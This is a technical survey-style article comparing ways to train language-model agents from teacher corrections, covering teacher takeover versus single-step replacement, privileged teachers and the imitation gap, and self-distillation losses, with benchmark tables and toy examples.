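A teacher that takes over a student's run can finish it or hand control back. Lauffer and colleagues, who measured how far cloned coding agents drift from their teacher, have the teacher finish the run. Lyu and colleagues have it replace one wrong step and then let the student continue. The choice determines which states get labels and whether the training data include examples of an agent recovering from a mistake.

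### Letting the teacher finish

Lauffer and colleagues call their method on-policy expert corrections. They produce each training run as follows:

1. Draw a switching turn at random, with every turn from 0 to 30 equally likely.
2. Let the student work until that turn. If it submits a patch first, discard the run.
3. Rewrite the history in the teacher's format, including the system message and earlier tool calls. The teacher gets no hint that another model wrote those turns.
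4. Let the teacher continue until the run ends.
5. Keep the run only if the patch passes all the unit tests and the run isn't too repetitive.
6. Train the student on the teacher's turns. The student's own turns stay in the context, but training doesn't teach the model to produce them. This is called loss masking.

Letting the teacher finish the run produces a patch that the tests can check, which a single suggested action does not. It also takes little compute. Lauffer points out in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that the models switch only once, so the teacher processes the student's history only once. In the earlier example of a 40-turn run, a single switch after turn 15 cuts the number of tokens processed from as many as 820,000 to 55,000.

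One of these runs is the transcript in which a student looked for a bug for 29 turns and got stuck rereading source files. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over, it spent its first two actions the same way, reading the next two chunks of the student's current file. It then noticed that the program accepted only a string where the user had supplied a list, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and fixed it.

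The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 2,000 of Claude's runs. The researchers trained it further on different mixtures and tested it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Further training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 teacher runs | 40.0% |

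The second and last rows use almost the same number of runs, but the one with corrections solved 20 more tasks. In a smaller comparison, a model trained on 961 corrections and 961 teacher runs solved 23 more tasks than one trained on 2,000 teacher runs. If the results were independent, each gap would be about one and a half standard errors or slightly less, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

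A rival model, SWE-smith-LM-32B, has a published score of 40.2%, which would match the best result here, but it solved only 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it. Their lower figure is plausible, because their own student with 3,000 further teacher runs is nearly the same model and scored 36.0%. It has the same base model and was trained on about 5,000 runs from the same collection. Within this set-up, the corrections seem to add about four points, but they don't beat the best published score.

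It's less clear what the students learned from the corrections. If they learned to escape from loops, they should get stuck less often than students trained only on teacher runs. Based on the percentages in GPT-5's classification of failures, the original student got stuck in a loop without submitting a patch about 40 times, compared with about 28 after training on 3,000 teacher runs and 29 after training on the best mixture. Both kinds of training reduced looping, but the corrections didn't visibly reduce it further.

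### Why a passing run can be bad training data

A run that passes the tests has a working patch, but its individual turns may still be poor. Some tasks are so easy that an agent can solve them despite repeating nearly the same action many times. Training on such a run can teach the student to repeat itself.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore remove a run if the agent takes exactly the same action three times in a row, or reads files 20 or more times in a row. They measured the effect of this filter and of masking at both student sizes. The 7-billion-parameter student learned from a weaker teacher, SWE-agent-LM-32B, with 1,000 of Claude's runs mixed in. Its scores below are for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks.

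| Training | 32B student, Verified | 7B student, Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Before the corrections | 31.2% | 13.3% |
| With masking and filtering | 40.0% | 17% |
| Without masking | 31.8% | 17% |
| Without filtering | 36.4% | 11% |

The filter removed only 3.6% of the 32B student's runs and 8.5% of the 7B student's. Although these runs all passed the tests, leaving them in made the 7B student worse than it was before training. With the filter, the 7B student solved 20.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with a published 15.2% for the SWE-smith model of the same size.

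The transcript with the 29 student turns contains more than 20 file reads in a row, so the filter would remove it if it counted the student's turns. Either the filter counts only the teacher's turns, or the researchers chose the example before filtering. The difference matters to anyone copying the method, because counting the student's turns could remove the runs in which a student gets badly stuck, and those runs also show how to get out.

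Masking made an even bigger difference for the 32B student. Training on the student's own turns, which include the mistakes the teacher had to repair, erased nearly all of the gain. The drop of 8.2 points is about 2.7 standard errors, so the evidence for masking is stronger than the evidence for the corrections. Training on complete runs by the student, again only those that passed, severely reduced the 32B student's score and did little for the 7B student. It's unclear why this hurt the smaller student less.

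### When to switch

When the switch comes later, the teacher takes over in a state that depends more on the student's own behavior. To test whether this helps, Lauffer and colleagues grouped 1,200 corrections by the turn at which the switch happened, took 372 from each group, and added 372 teacher runs to each set.

| Teacher takes over | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Turns 0–6 | 31.0% |
| Turns 7–15 | 32.4% |
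| Turns 16–30 | 32.6% |

They conclude that later switching works better, but the first and last rows differ by only eight tasks, about half a standard error. The groups also differ in other ways. A run reaches a late switch only if the student hasn't submitted a patch by then, which probably means the task is harder, and the teacher may have fewer turns left to demonstrate. None of the three groups did much better than the student did before this training, when it scored 31.2%.

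### Replacing one wrong step

Lyu and colleagues' method, SCoRe, keeps the teacher's part as short as possible. In the main experiment, the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The agents answer mathematics and research questions in at most eight steps, by writing short programs that calculate or search the web.

The student first learns the format by cloning teacher runs on 20% of the tasks. It then attempts the other tasks alone. When it gets one wrong, the teacher reads the whole run alongside the correct answer, finds the first wrong step, and writes a replacement for that step only. The student resumes from there. If it fails again, the teacher corrects a later step. After five failed attempts, the researchers label the task "Hard-to-Teach". They keep a corrected run for supervised training only if its final answer is right.

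In one example, a point D lies on side BC of a triangle, BA, AD and DC have equal lengths, and angle ACD is 22.5°. The student has to find angle ABC. Its first step gives angle CAD as 135°, when it should be 22.5° because AD equals DC. The teacher corrects only that number. The student then works out that angle ADC is 135°, so angle ADB is 45°, and angle ABC must also be 45°.

Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction. That correction used an average of 811 tokens for mathematics and 1,260 for search, including the teacher's input. The teacher judges the run with hindsight, which is useful because some mistakes become obvious only after later results.

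A right final answer after a correction doesn't prove that the original step was wrong. One question was which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned, and the reference answer was the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. The student answered with an Ivor Novello Award, which members of the band had also won. The teacher, who could see the reference answer, called this an error and replaced the step with a search for the band's induction into the Hall of Fame. The student's next answer matched the reference, so the correction passed.

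SCoRe then trains the student on the entire corrected run, including the student's own turns, which masking would exclude. The two results are compatible because the student's turns differ in quality. Lauffer and colleagues switch at a random turn, so the student's part can contain any number of mistakes. SCoRe has already replaced the steps that the teacher judged wrong, and its eight-step limit leaves little room for long loops.

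### Practicing from the point of the error

After this supervised stage, the student practices with reinforcement learning, starting from the steps just before its original error. The reward depends on the final answer and on the step where the student went wrong before:

- Full reward if the final answer is correct.
- 0.5 if the answer is wrong but the student's first new step matches the teacher's correction.
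- 0.1 if that step is well formed and differs from both the correction and the original error.
- 0 otherwise.

The learning algorithm is GRPO, which compares each rollout with others that start from the same point. Suppose the shop's student makes four attempts from the order page, and none of them changes the address. In one it presses Edit but mistypes the address, in another it presses Back, and in the other two it presses Reorder. The rewards are 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.15, so GRPO makes Edit more likely and the other actions less likely. If only the final result were rewarded, all four attempts would score zero and the student would learn nothing. The student can still ignore the teacher's correction and earn full reward if it finds the right answer another way.

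Starting near the error also lets fewer random choices affect the result, which should make the updates less noisy. Lyu and colleagues prove an upper bound on this noise that shrinks as the starting point moves later. If rewards lose 10% of their value per step, starting at step 5 of an eight-step run lowers the bound about tenfold, though the noise itself may fall by less.

They tested the method on 12 benchmarks. Eight cover mathematics and factual questions, and the other four involve longer web searches. The table gives average scores. They used a newer student, Qwen3-8B, for the search benchmarks, so the table's two columns are for different models.

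| Model or training | Eight reasoning benchmarks | Four search benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The 72B teacher | 51.1 | 27.3 |
| Behavior cloning | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Cloning, then GRPO on whole runs | 48.2 | 22.2 |
| Cloning, then ARPO (another reinforcement learning method) | 49.2 | 25.8 |
| SCoRe's supervised stage only | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| Full SCoRe | 52.3 | 30.5 |

On the reasoning benchmarks, full SCoRe beats cloning by 9.3 points, of which 3.1 come from supervised training on the corrected runs and 6.2 from reinforcement learning. The score falls from 52.3 to 48.4 if the student practices from the beginning of each task instead of from the steps before the error, and to 49.7 if it gets no bonus at the corrected step. Doubling the number of corrected runs in the supervised stage, from about 5,000 to 10,000, brought no clear improvement. So the teacher's corrections seem to be most useful for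 choosing where the student should practice.

Two methods with more supervision from a teacher scored lower on the search benchmarks. On-policy distillation scored 24.2, and rewarding the student for each step the teacher approved of scored 25.5. The distillation experiment used a different teacher, because the teacher had to come from the student's model family.

Lyu and colleagues also held out 200 Hard-to-Teach tasks, which the student had failed even with repeated corrections. After supervised training, the student solved 17.3% of the mathematics tasks and 20.4% of the search tasks. These rates rose to 24.3% and 26.3% after reinforcement learning. Some of the initial rise from zero may be luck, because the researchers chose tasks the student had already failed, and a fresh attempt can succeed without any training. The further rise after reinforcement learning is harder to explain this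 way.

### What SCoRe's linear bound assumes

Lyu and colleagues argue that correcting the first error stops mistakes from compounding. With T steps and ε as the highest rate at which student and teacher disagree at any step, measured in states the student reaches by itself, they give the bound

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε

The DAgger bound has the form uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost. The bound here has no u because its proof assumes that whenever the student acts as the teacher would, the student's cost at that step is no higher than the teacher's cost on the teacher's own route. This assumption is false if an earlier mistake has already done lasting damage.

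Suppose the shop's student has a 1% chance at each of 30 steps of placing a second order that nobody can cancel. After that, no action helps, so the student and teacher agree on everything. They therefore disagree at most 1% of the time at each step. If every step after the mistake adds a loss of 1, the expected extra loss is about 4, but the bound allows only 0.3.

Lyu and colleagues first define the cost as 1 for each step at which the policy acts incorrectly. If acting incorrectly means disagreeing with the teacher, the bound holds but adds little to the assumption behind it. For example, a student that disagrees with its teacher in at most 1% of the states it visits makes at most 0.3 such mistakes on average in 30 steps, though a single mistake could still ruin the task.

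The other difficulty is showing that ε is small. In training, the teacher replaces the wrong step, so the corrected runs don't contain the situations that would have followed it. The student has to handle those situations itself in deployment, where nobody replaces the step. The reinforcement learning stage lets the student continue after new mistakes, but it labels the later steps only by the final result. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound depends on its assumptions and doesn't guarantee that distribution shift goes away.

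### What each method leaves out

The two versions of Run B show what each kind of intervention can teach. The teacher can either take over just after the student presses Reorder or go back and replace that press.

| Effect of pressing Reorder | Teacher takes over and finishes | Teacher replaces the press |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a form | Labels for Back, Edit, typing and Save | Label for Edit; the form never appears |
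| Places a permanent order | No labels, if the outcome check counts orders | Label for Edit, if the run can restart from before the order |

A teacher that finishes the run can demonstrate recovery. But keeping only successful runs removes examples of unrecoverable mistakes, which are the ones an agent most needs to avoid. In Lauffer and colleagues' first batch of corrections for the 32B student, 62.3% of runs passed the tests. Replacing the wrong step works even when the original mistake was permanent, but the student never sees what to do after making it. This approach also requires restarting the task from the middle, which is easier with a Python program than with a live shop.

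Long completions also become less relevant as they go on. The teacher's first turn responds to a situation the student created, but its twentieth follows 19 of its own turns, much as in an ordinary demonstration. The 961 corrections therefore contain at most 961 turns in which the teacher responds directly to the student's last action. This may be one reason Li, Qiang and colleagues got better results from mixing turns than from having the teacher finish. The long completions may still have taught something useful, since 15.7% of the 4B student's failed patches changed the wrong file after training on them, compared with 19.7% after mixing turns.

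A single correction puts all of the teacher's effort where the student went wrong, but only if the teacher finds the right step. A random switch doesn't require finding that step. Judges are poor at finding it in long runs, so a single-correction method that works with eight steps may not work with 80.

### Handing back once the student can finish

*VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the teacher in control only until the student can finish the task alone. It uses the teacher only when every rollout in a GRPO group fails with the same reward, which leaves nothing to compare. The method restores a late state from one of the failed runs and has the teacher try to finish from there, moving to earlier states if necessary. Once the teacher succeeds, the method restores states along the teacher's route and has the student try to finish from each one. It returns control to the student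 at the earliest tested state where the student succeeds, and confirms the choice with fresh attempts.

In Run B, the teacher might only have to press Back on the reorder form. If the student then presses Edit and finishes, the training run consists of the student's mistake, one teacher action, and the steps the student takes to finish. If the student presses Reorder again, the teacher has to stay in control for at least one more step. The student trains on the teacher's actions and on its own successful ending. It also learns to prefer the teacher's action to its own at the first point where they differ.

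A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 94.8% in ALFWorld, the household simulation, compared with 59.4% under ordinary GRPO. In WebShop it scored 77.3%, compared with 71.6%. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of having a teacher from the benefit of handing control back early. In runs with a 7B student, the teacher and student generated little additional text, 1.8% and 2.6% of the normal amount. But the method needs an environment that can return to any saved state.

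*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes two other ways to decide. According to the survey, DASH-OPD hands control over when disagreement between student and teacher has built up over several turns, and uses a different threshold for handing it back so that control doesn't change at every small disagreement. FTB compares how the student continues with and without a short teacher intervention, and keeps the intervention only if it helps, as judged by the teacher's preferences rather than by whether the task succeeds.

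A fixed limit is simpler. In *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the student act for five or ten turns, depending on the environment, and then the teacher for at most five more. They collect new student openings throughout training, train only on the teacher's turns, and keep failed runs as well as successful ones. The table gives success rates for a 1.7B student with a 32B teacher.

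| Environment | Student before training | On-policy distillation | Short teacher continuations | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 19.4% | 22.3% | 40.0% | 52.1% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| TextCraft, a crafting game | 23.0% | 29.5% | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| BabyAI | 38.3% | 43.1% | 67.5% | 83.3% |
| SearchQA, web search | 30.5% | 29.6% | 39.1% | 55.1% |

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the student got labels only for turns 11 to 15, yet it improved at the whole task. So a teacher can be useful without finishing the run, and training can work without checking whether the run succeeded. Methods that vary how much of the run the student controls came closer to these results than ordinary distillation did, and one did slightly better on BabyAI.

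The student's continuation after the teacher hands back control may matter less than *VH-GPO* suggests. *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (2026) tested on-policy distillation with the student writing 0, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens after an intervention, and found that good results didn't require long continuations. However, that method trains on the teacher's judgments of the text, while *VH-GPO* needs the student to finish in order to check whether the handoff worked.

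The teacher can also leave the student in control throughout. *SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the teacher decide after each turn whether to skip it or apply weak or full supervision, then reduces the weight further if the teacher is unsure which words should come next. This improved success on unseen ALFWorld tasks by up to 13.3% relative to ordinary distillation. The method avoids penalizing harmless choices such as the search in Run A, but the teacher never demonstrates what should happen after a correction.

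### Why the results don't rank the two methods

The gains over behavior cloning, four points for Lauffer and colleagues and nine for Lyu and colleagues, measure different things. Lauffer and colleagues tested bug fixing, where a run can take up to 80 turns. Their teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took over partway through without access to the solution, and their 32B coding student had already trained on 2,000 of the teacher's runs. Lyu and colleagues tested questions that the agent must answer in eight steps or fewer. Their teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the correct answer along with the finished runs, and their 7B student started from a general-purpose model with a short introduction to tools.

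The training methods also differ. SCoRe got most of its gain from reinforcement learning, while on-policy expert corrections use only supervised training. The supervised stages alone gained about 4 and 3.1 points, but these gains aren't directly comparable because one is measured on a set of bug fixes and the other on an average of mathematics and search scores.

A fair test would use one student, one teacher and one set of repository tasks. The researchers would start from the same failed student runs, let the teacher finish the task in some copies and correct only one step in others, and train on each set with the same number of teacher tokens. They could then apply the same reinforcement learning to both trained students. They would need to report results separately for mistakes the agent could undo and mistakes it couldn't, because an average could hide opposite results.

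## What goes wrong when the teacher knows more than the agent?

A privileged teacher sees information the student won't have, such as the reference solution or the hidden state of the environment. Lyu and colleagues' teacher, for example, had the correct answer when it looked for a student's first mistake. A privileged teacher can label states where an ordinary one would have to guess. But its labels may depend on facts the student can't see, and a student that copies them learns to guess those facts instead of finding them out.

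Much of the early work uses simulators, where a program can read the full state of the world. *Learning by Cheating* (2019) trained a driving agent that saw the true layout of the simulated streets, then used it to teach an agent with only a camera. *Coaching a Teachable Student* (2023) also trains a camera-based driver this way. EMMA (2024) trains an agent that sees images, using a teacher that works in a parallel text version of the same world. *To Distill or Decide?* describes the appeal as separating "learning to see" from "learning to act". The teacher solves the task from the simulator's records, and the student only has to connect its observations to the teacher's actions.

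For language models, the extra information can make labels much better. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues had the model replace its first wrong step on each of 334 mathematics problems, then continue from the replacement 32 times. It solved 80 problems at least once if it had seen a reference solution while writing the replacement, 47 if it hadn't, and 29 if it continued from the original wrong step.

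### Two doors and a sign

A prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. A sign shows which door is right, and opening the wrong one ends the run. The teacher knows where the prize is, so it opens the right door without reading the sign.

| What the student has seen | Label if the prize is on the left | Label if the prize is on the right | Student that best fits the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
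| Nothing yet | Open left | Open right | Opens each door half the time |
| The sign, naming the left door | Open left | – | Opens left |
| The sign, naming the right door | – | Open right | Opens right |

At the start, half of the labels are "open left" and half are "open right", and the student can't tell the two kinds of run apart. It minimizes the log loss by giving each door a probability of 50%. Any probability it gives to reading the sign leaves less for the doors and raises the loss. The trained student therefore wins half of its runs, although a student that read the sign first would win all of them.

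More relabeling doesn't help. If an early student reads the sign, the teacher labels the next state with the right door, and the student learns what the sign means. But the label for the state before the sign is still a door, so the next student is still trained to pick a door without reading. Collecting more runs only brings the student closer to an even split between the doors. DAgger's bound holds but guarantees little, because even the best student disagrees with the teacher half the time at the start of a run. Discarding failed runs doesn't help either, since every run by the teacher wins the prize.

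AggreVaTe labels an action with the teacher's cost of finishing afterwards, which at least favors reading the sign over guessing a door. Guessing loses half the time, while the run always succeeds if the student reads the sign and the teacher then finishes. But the teacher doesn't need the sign, so it would also succeed if the student stared at the wall first. Reading and staring therefore get the same label if they take the same time.

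The same thing can happen in the shop when a customer asks to change the address on "the lamp I ordered last week" and gives no order number. A teacher that can query the database finds the number and types it into the search box. The student can't know the number, so the closest it can get to this label is to type a made-up one that looks right. In a code repository, a teacher with the reference patch can open the faulty file at once, and its student learns to guess the file from the bug report.

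How much this matters depends on how often the student guesses right. Many bug reports name the faulty file, which leaves the student little to look up. But over a long run, the student makes more guesses and is more likely to get at least one wrong. A student that guesses five independent facts, each with an 80% chance of being right, gets all five right only 33% of the time.

### The imitation gap

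Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, give the general rule behind the two doors. Let o be what the student observes, and let s be the full state, which the teacher sees. If the student can represent every policy that depends only on o, and training minimizes cross-entropy, the result is

π(a | o) = average of π*(a | s) over the training states s that look like o to the student

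where π* is the teacher. The difference between this averaged policy and the teacher's is the imitation gap. A larger or more flexible student doesn't close it, because the rule already assumes a student that can fit anything its observations allow.

The average can be a very poor policy even where nothing is fatal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. The best it can do is walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. A teacher that knows where the goal is labels the steps "left" in half of the runs and "right" in the other half, so the student steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If the ends are 10 steps from the middle and the student sees one step ahead, the best policy reaches the goal in 19 steps on average, while the student trained on the teacher's labels takes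 91.

Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version in which they could vary how far the teacher and the student saw. They trained 25 students for each combination and ran each one 200 times. Students came close to the best possible result when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. They did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther, although the largest differences weren't always the most harmful. So giving a teacher more information can make it less useful to the student, even though it gets better at the task.

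*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning With Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) also proves that copying a privileged expert can fail to find a near-optimal policy. *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls an expert "impossibly good" if its extra information lets it earn more reward than any student without that information could. The paper derives criteria that an expert must meet before its advice alone can lead a student to the best policy available to it. The two-door teacher must fail these criteria because it never recommends reading the sign.

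### Learning when to ignore the teacher

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, has the student copy the teacher only where copying is possible, and learn from rewards elsewhere. Its loss for each state is

w(s) · imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) · reinforcement learning loss, with w(s) = e^(−α·d(s))

To find d(s), ADVISOR trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using only the student's observations. The distance d(s) is the KL divergence between the teacher's choice and the auxiliary policy's, and α determines how quickly the weight on imitation falls as d(s) grows.

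In the two-door game, the auxiliary policy gives the correct door a probability of 50% before the student reads the sign, so d is ln 2, or 0.69. With α = 4, the weight on imitation is 1/16. After the student reads the sign, the auxiliary policy matches the teacher, so d is zero and the weight is 1. The student therefore learns what the sign means from the teacher, and it learns from the rewards that reading the sign helps. This works only if the task has a usable reward and the student at least occasionally tries reading the sign.

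The weight on imitation can also be high where the teacher's advice is bad for the student. Suppose the prize is on the left in 95% of runs. The auxiliary policy then opens the left door 95% of the time, and the weight is 0.81 in runs where the prize is on the left. Early training therefore mostly trains the student to open the left door, although reading the sign would avoid losing the other 5% of runs.

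The researchers built a harder door game to test the method. One door opens with a fixed code the student doesn't know and gives a reward of 1. The other doors open freely, but one gives a reward of 2, the rest give −2, and the student can't tell which is which. The teacher always goes to the door with the reward of 2. With four doors, a student that copies the teacher has to guess among the three unlocked ones and gets an average reward of −0.67, while one that always enters the code gets 1. The table shows results for this game and three other tasks. In the first two rows, each score is the expected best result from 10 random choices of training settings.

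| Task | Rewards only | Imitation only | Other combinations of the two | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors with a code (reward) | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Crossing lava, with a teacher that acts randomly near the goal (reward) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Walking to given coordinates in a realistic building (success) | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Finding a type of object in a realistic building (success) | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

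In the door game, ADVISOR reached the best score possible for an agent that doesn't know where the prize is. The code is the same every time, so a student can copy it. This is probably why agents trained with ADVISOR learned the code and agents trained on rewards alone did not.

The object search is closer to what a language-model agent does, since the student has to look for something without knowing where it is. Imitation did worst there, with less than half the success rate of training on rewards alone. ADVISOR learned faster, succeeding 22.7% of the time after a tenth of the training, compared with 11.1% for rewards alone. But it finished slightly behind, and by then the student seems to have had little left to learn from the teacher.

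Walsman and colleagues also add rewards when the expert doesn't meet their criteria. Their method, ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower), outperformed several strong baselines in Minigrid, a set of grid worlds, and ViZDoom, based on the video game Doom.

### One model as both student and teacher

A language model can be its own privileged teacher if a developer adds information to the teacher's prompt. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) defines self-distillation as using the same model in both roles, with only the context differing. Developers don't need a stronger model, and the teacher improves along with the student.

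Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the teacher one or both of two things. One is the environment's output, such as an error message with the line that crashed. The other is a correct solution that the student found in another attempt at the same question. The teacher then rereads the student's original answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The label for a token y is

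log π(y | x, f, earlier tokens) − log π(y | x, earlier tokens)

where x is the question and f is the extra information. This is the log ratio from on-policy distillation, with the better-informed copy of the model in place of a separate teacher. The teacher generates no text, so the extra cost is small.

In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The student's function includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The labels turn negative where the function conflicts with the feedback and stay near zero elsewhere, even though the teacher never receives a corrected function.

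The example also contains a small imitation gap. "All numbers from 1 to n" normally includes n, so the student gave a reasonable answer, and the feedback revealed a preference the question didn't mention. If half of the users wanted n included and half didn't, the labels would push the student to choose at random, even though it could have asked the user.

On competitive programming problems with error messages, Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% with self-distillation and 41.2% with GRPO, and self-distillation reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. On science questions and tool calls, where the teacher saw only correct solutions from other attempts, self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% in chemistry with self-distillation and 74.5% with GRPO, but in biology GRPO led 59.9% to 56.8%.

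In most of these question-answering tasks, the question contains what the student needs, so a capable enough student could reason its way to the answer. The teacher's extra knowledge lets it skip some of that reasoning. An agent, however, often lacks facts that are in a file or on a web page it hasn't opened, and it can't get them by reasoning. Results on question answering may therefore be weak evidence about agents.

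### When a better teacher makes the student worse

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows that self-distillation can lower the student's reward even when the teacher earns more than the student and the task has no hidden state. The cause is the reverse KL loss. Suppose a student can choose an excellent, a mediocre or a bad answer, with the rewards and probabilities in the table. The last two columns show the student after one small idealized step toward the teacher.

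| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse KL step | After a cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 60% | 8.4% | 10.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 75% | 1% | 63.7% | 67.6% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 39% | 28.0% | 21.9% |
| Average reward | | 0.425 | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.443 |

The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so reverse KL strongly pushes down the student's probability of giving it. The freed probability goes to the other two answers in proportion to how likely the student already was to give them, adjusted by the teacher's preferences. Most of it goes to the bad answer, because the student was four times as likely to give that as the excellent one. If the student kept training against the same teacher, it would eventually match the teacher and earn more reward. But in self-distillation the next teacher comes from the updated student, so a drop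 in reward can carry over into the next round.

Their method, DistIL, replaces reverse KL with the cross-entropy DAgger uses, but with the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens as the target instead of a single action. In the idealized case, a step of size η changes the student from π to the mixture (1 − η)π + ηπ_T, where π_T is the teacher. The reward therefore changes by η times the teacher's lead, here 0.1 × 0.18, and can't fall as long as the teacher is better. The teacher can be given execution traces, a correct solution, or just whether the final answer was right. Like relabeling, DistIL can work from the teacher's text alone, so a human expert could also provide the labels.

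DistIL also assigns an early token some of the responsibility for disagreements between student and teacher later in the answer. Most self-distillation methods compare the two one token at a time and ignore how an early choice leads to later disagreements. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which token-by-token training settles at a reward of 1/3, while training that includes the later disagreements reaches 2/5. In experiments with Qwen3-8B on biology, chemistry, materials science and physics questions, DistIL generally did better than Hübotter and colleagues' method and was more stable. On biology, the older method's chance of finding at least one right answer in 16 tries fell markedly after about 100 training steps.

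However, DistIL doesn't close the imitation gap. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as Weihs and colleagues' rule, so a two-door student trained with it still opens a door at random. The guarantee of improvement doesn't carry over because the student can't follow one teacher when the prize is on the left and another when it's on the right. It can only follow their average, which wins half the time. Later disagreements don't help either, because the student and teacher agree on everything after the sign.

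Reverse KL can do better here. When two teachers disagree and the student can't tell which one applies, reverse KL trains the student toward a geometric average of their probabilities, which sharply lowers the probability of any action that either teacher rejects. Suppose the teacher gives the right door 98%, reading the sign 1.9% and the wrong door 0.1%. A student trained with cross-entropy reads the sign 1.9% of the time, while one trained with reverse KL reads it 23% of the time. If the teacher gave the wrong door only 0.001%, the reverse KL student would read the sign about three quarters of the time. The safer loss therefore depends on whether the teacher is merely better at the task or knows something the student can't.

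### Correcting a single step with the reference solution

InT uses its privileged information more sparingly. The model reads the problem, its own failed attempt and a reference solution, checks the attempt step by step, and writes a replacement for the first wrong step. Most replacements are shorter than 200 tokens, while a full attempt averages nearly 7,000. InT discards any replacement that contains the final answer, and keeps the others only if the model then solves the problem in at least one of 32 attempts.

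The model trains on the steps before the mistake and on the replacement, but not on what follows. In a test on 235 problems, it solved 202 at least once. Leaving out the earlier steps reduced this to 162, probably because the model then opened its solutions differently and the correction no longer applied. When the earlier steps were kept but the successful continuation was added, the number fell to 111. The researchers suggest that copying complete solutions leaves the model with fewer approaches to try in later reinforcement learning.

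Yang, Bai and colleagues report averages of 33.7 for InT followed by reinforcement learning and 28.3 for reinforcement learning alone, but these include the problems used for training. The table excludes those problems and averages the four test sets, two of which allow eight attempts per problem.

| Training of the 4B model | Average on the four test sets |
|---|---|
| None | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 32.0 |
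| RL with the start of a reference solution as a hint | 29.9 |
| Copying reference solutions, then RL | 21.2 |
| Copying its own full rewrites of failed solutions, then RL | 28.7 |
| InT, then RL | 34.9 |

InT's lead over plain reinforcement learning shrinks from 5.5 points to 3, but InT still does better than every other use of the reference solutions. Training the model to copy the solutions made it worse than it was before training. Of all the training texts, the reference solutions were the least likely under the original model, and InT's were the most likely because the model had written nearly all of them itself. How likely the training text is under the original model may matter as much as the choice of step.

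All of this concerns mathematics, where the student could in principle have found the replacement step alone. For an agent, deleting replacements that contain the final answer wouldn't catch a step that makes sense only to someone who knows that answer. Lyu and colleagues' correction for the "Smoke on the Water" question had this flaw, because the search it gave the student already included the award from the reference answer.

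### Evidence from agents, and limits on the teacher

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) compares several methods on SWE-bench Verified and on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. Self-distillation alone left every student worse than before training. Adding it to GRPO with a weight of only 0.01 was less damaging but still did far worse than GRPO alone. RLSD and OPID, which use the privileged view differently, did not collapse. In both methods, the reward determines whether a run is encouraged or discouraged, and the better-informed teacher only adjusts how strongly.

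The paper attributes the collapse to the distillation loss rather than the privileged information, because all of the methods had the same information. That shows the information doesn't always cause a collapse. But distillation copies the teacher's choices most directly, so leaked facts would do the most harm there. In the two-door game, a student that reads the sign always wins and one that guesses wins half the time, so a method that follows the reward will favor reading as long as the teacher doesn't boost lucky guesses too much. The results fit either explanation. Final scores don't show why a student failed, but counting how often each student looked something up before acting would help separate the two explanations.

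Another way to add information is to show the teacher the result of the student's action and have it score that action again, as in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026). This works well for mistakes such as pressing Reorder, where the result reveals a second order. It may work less well for actions that gather information. If the student searches a repository and finds the faulty file, a teacher that has already seen the search results may favor opening the file directly over searching for it.

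Developers can reduce the damage by limiting what the teacher knows. The teacher used by Lauffer and colleagues never saw the solution, so it had to investigate the bug itself, and its students could copy the investigation. If the teacher isn't fixed, developers can also train it together with the student so that it adapts to what the student can see. Weihs and colleagues describe this approach, which comes from Warrington and colleagues.

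The form of the information also matters. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares seven forms, including recorded actions, summaries and checklists, in household, app and customer-service tasks. For the customer with the lamp, a recorded action would contain the order number. A checklist could instead tell the teacher to find the order in the customer's history and open it, which is advice the student can follow.

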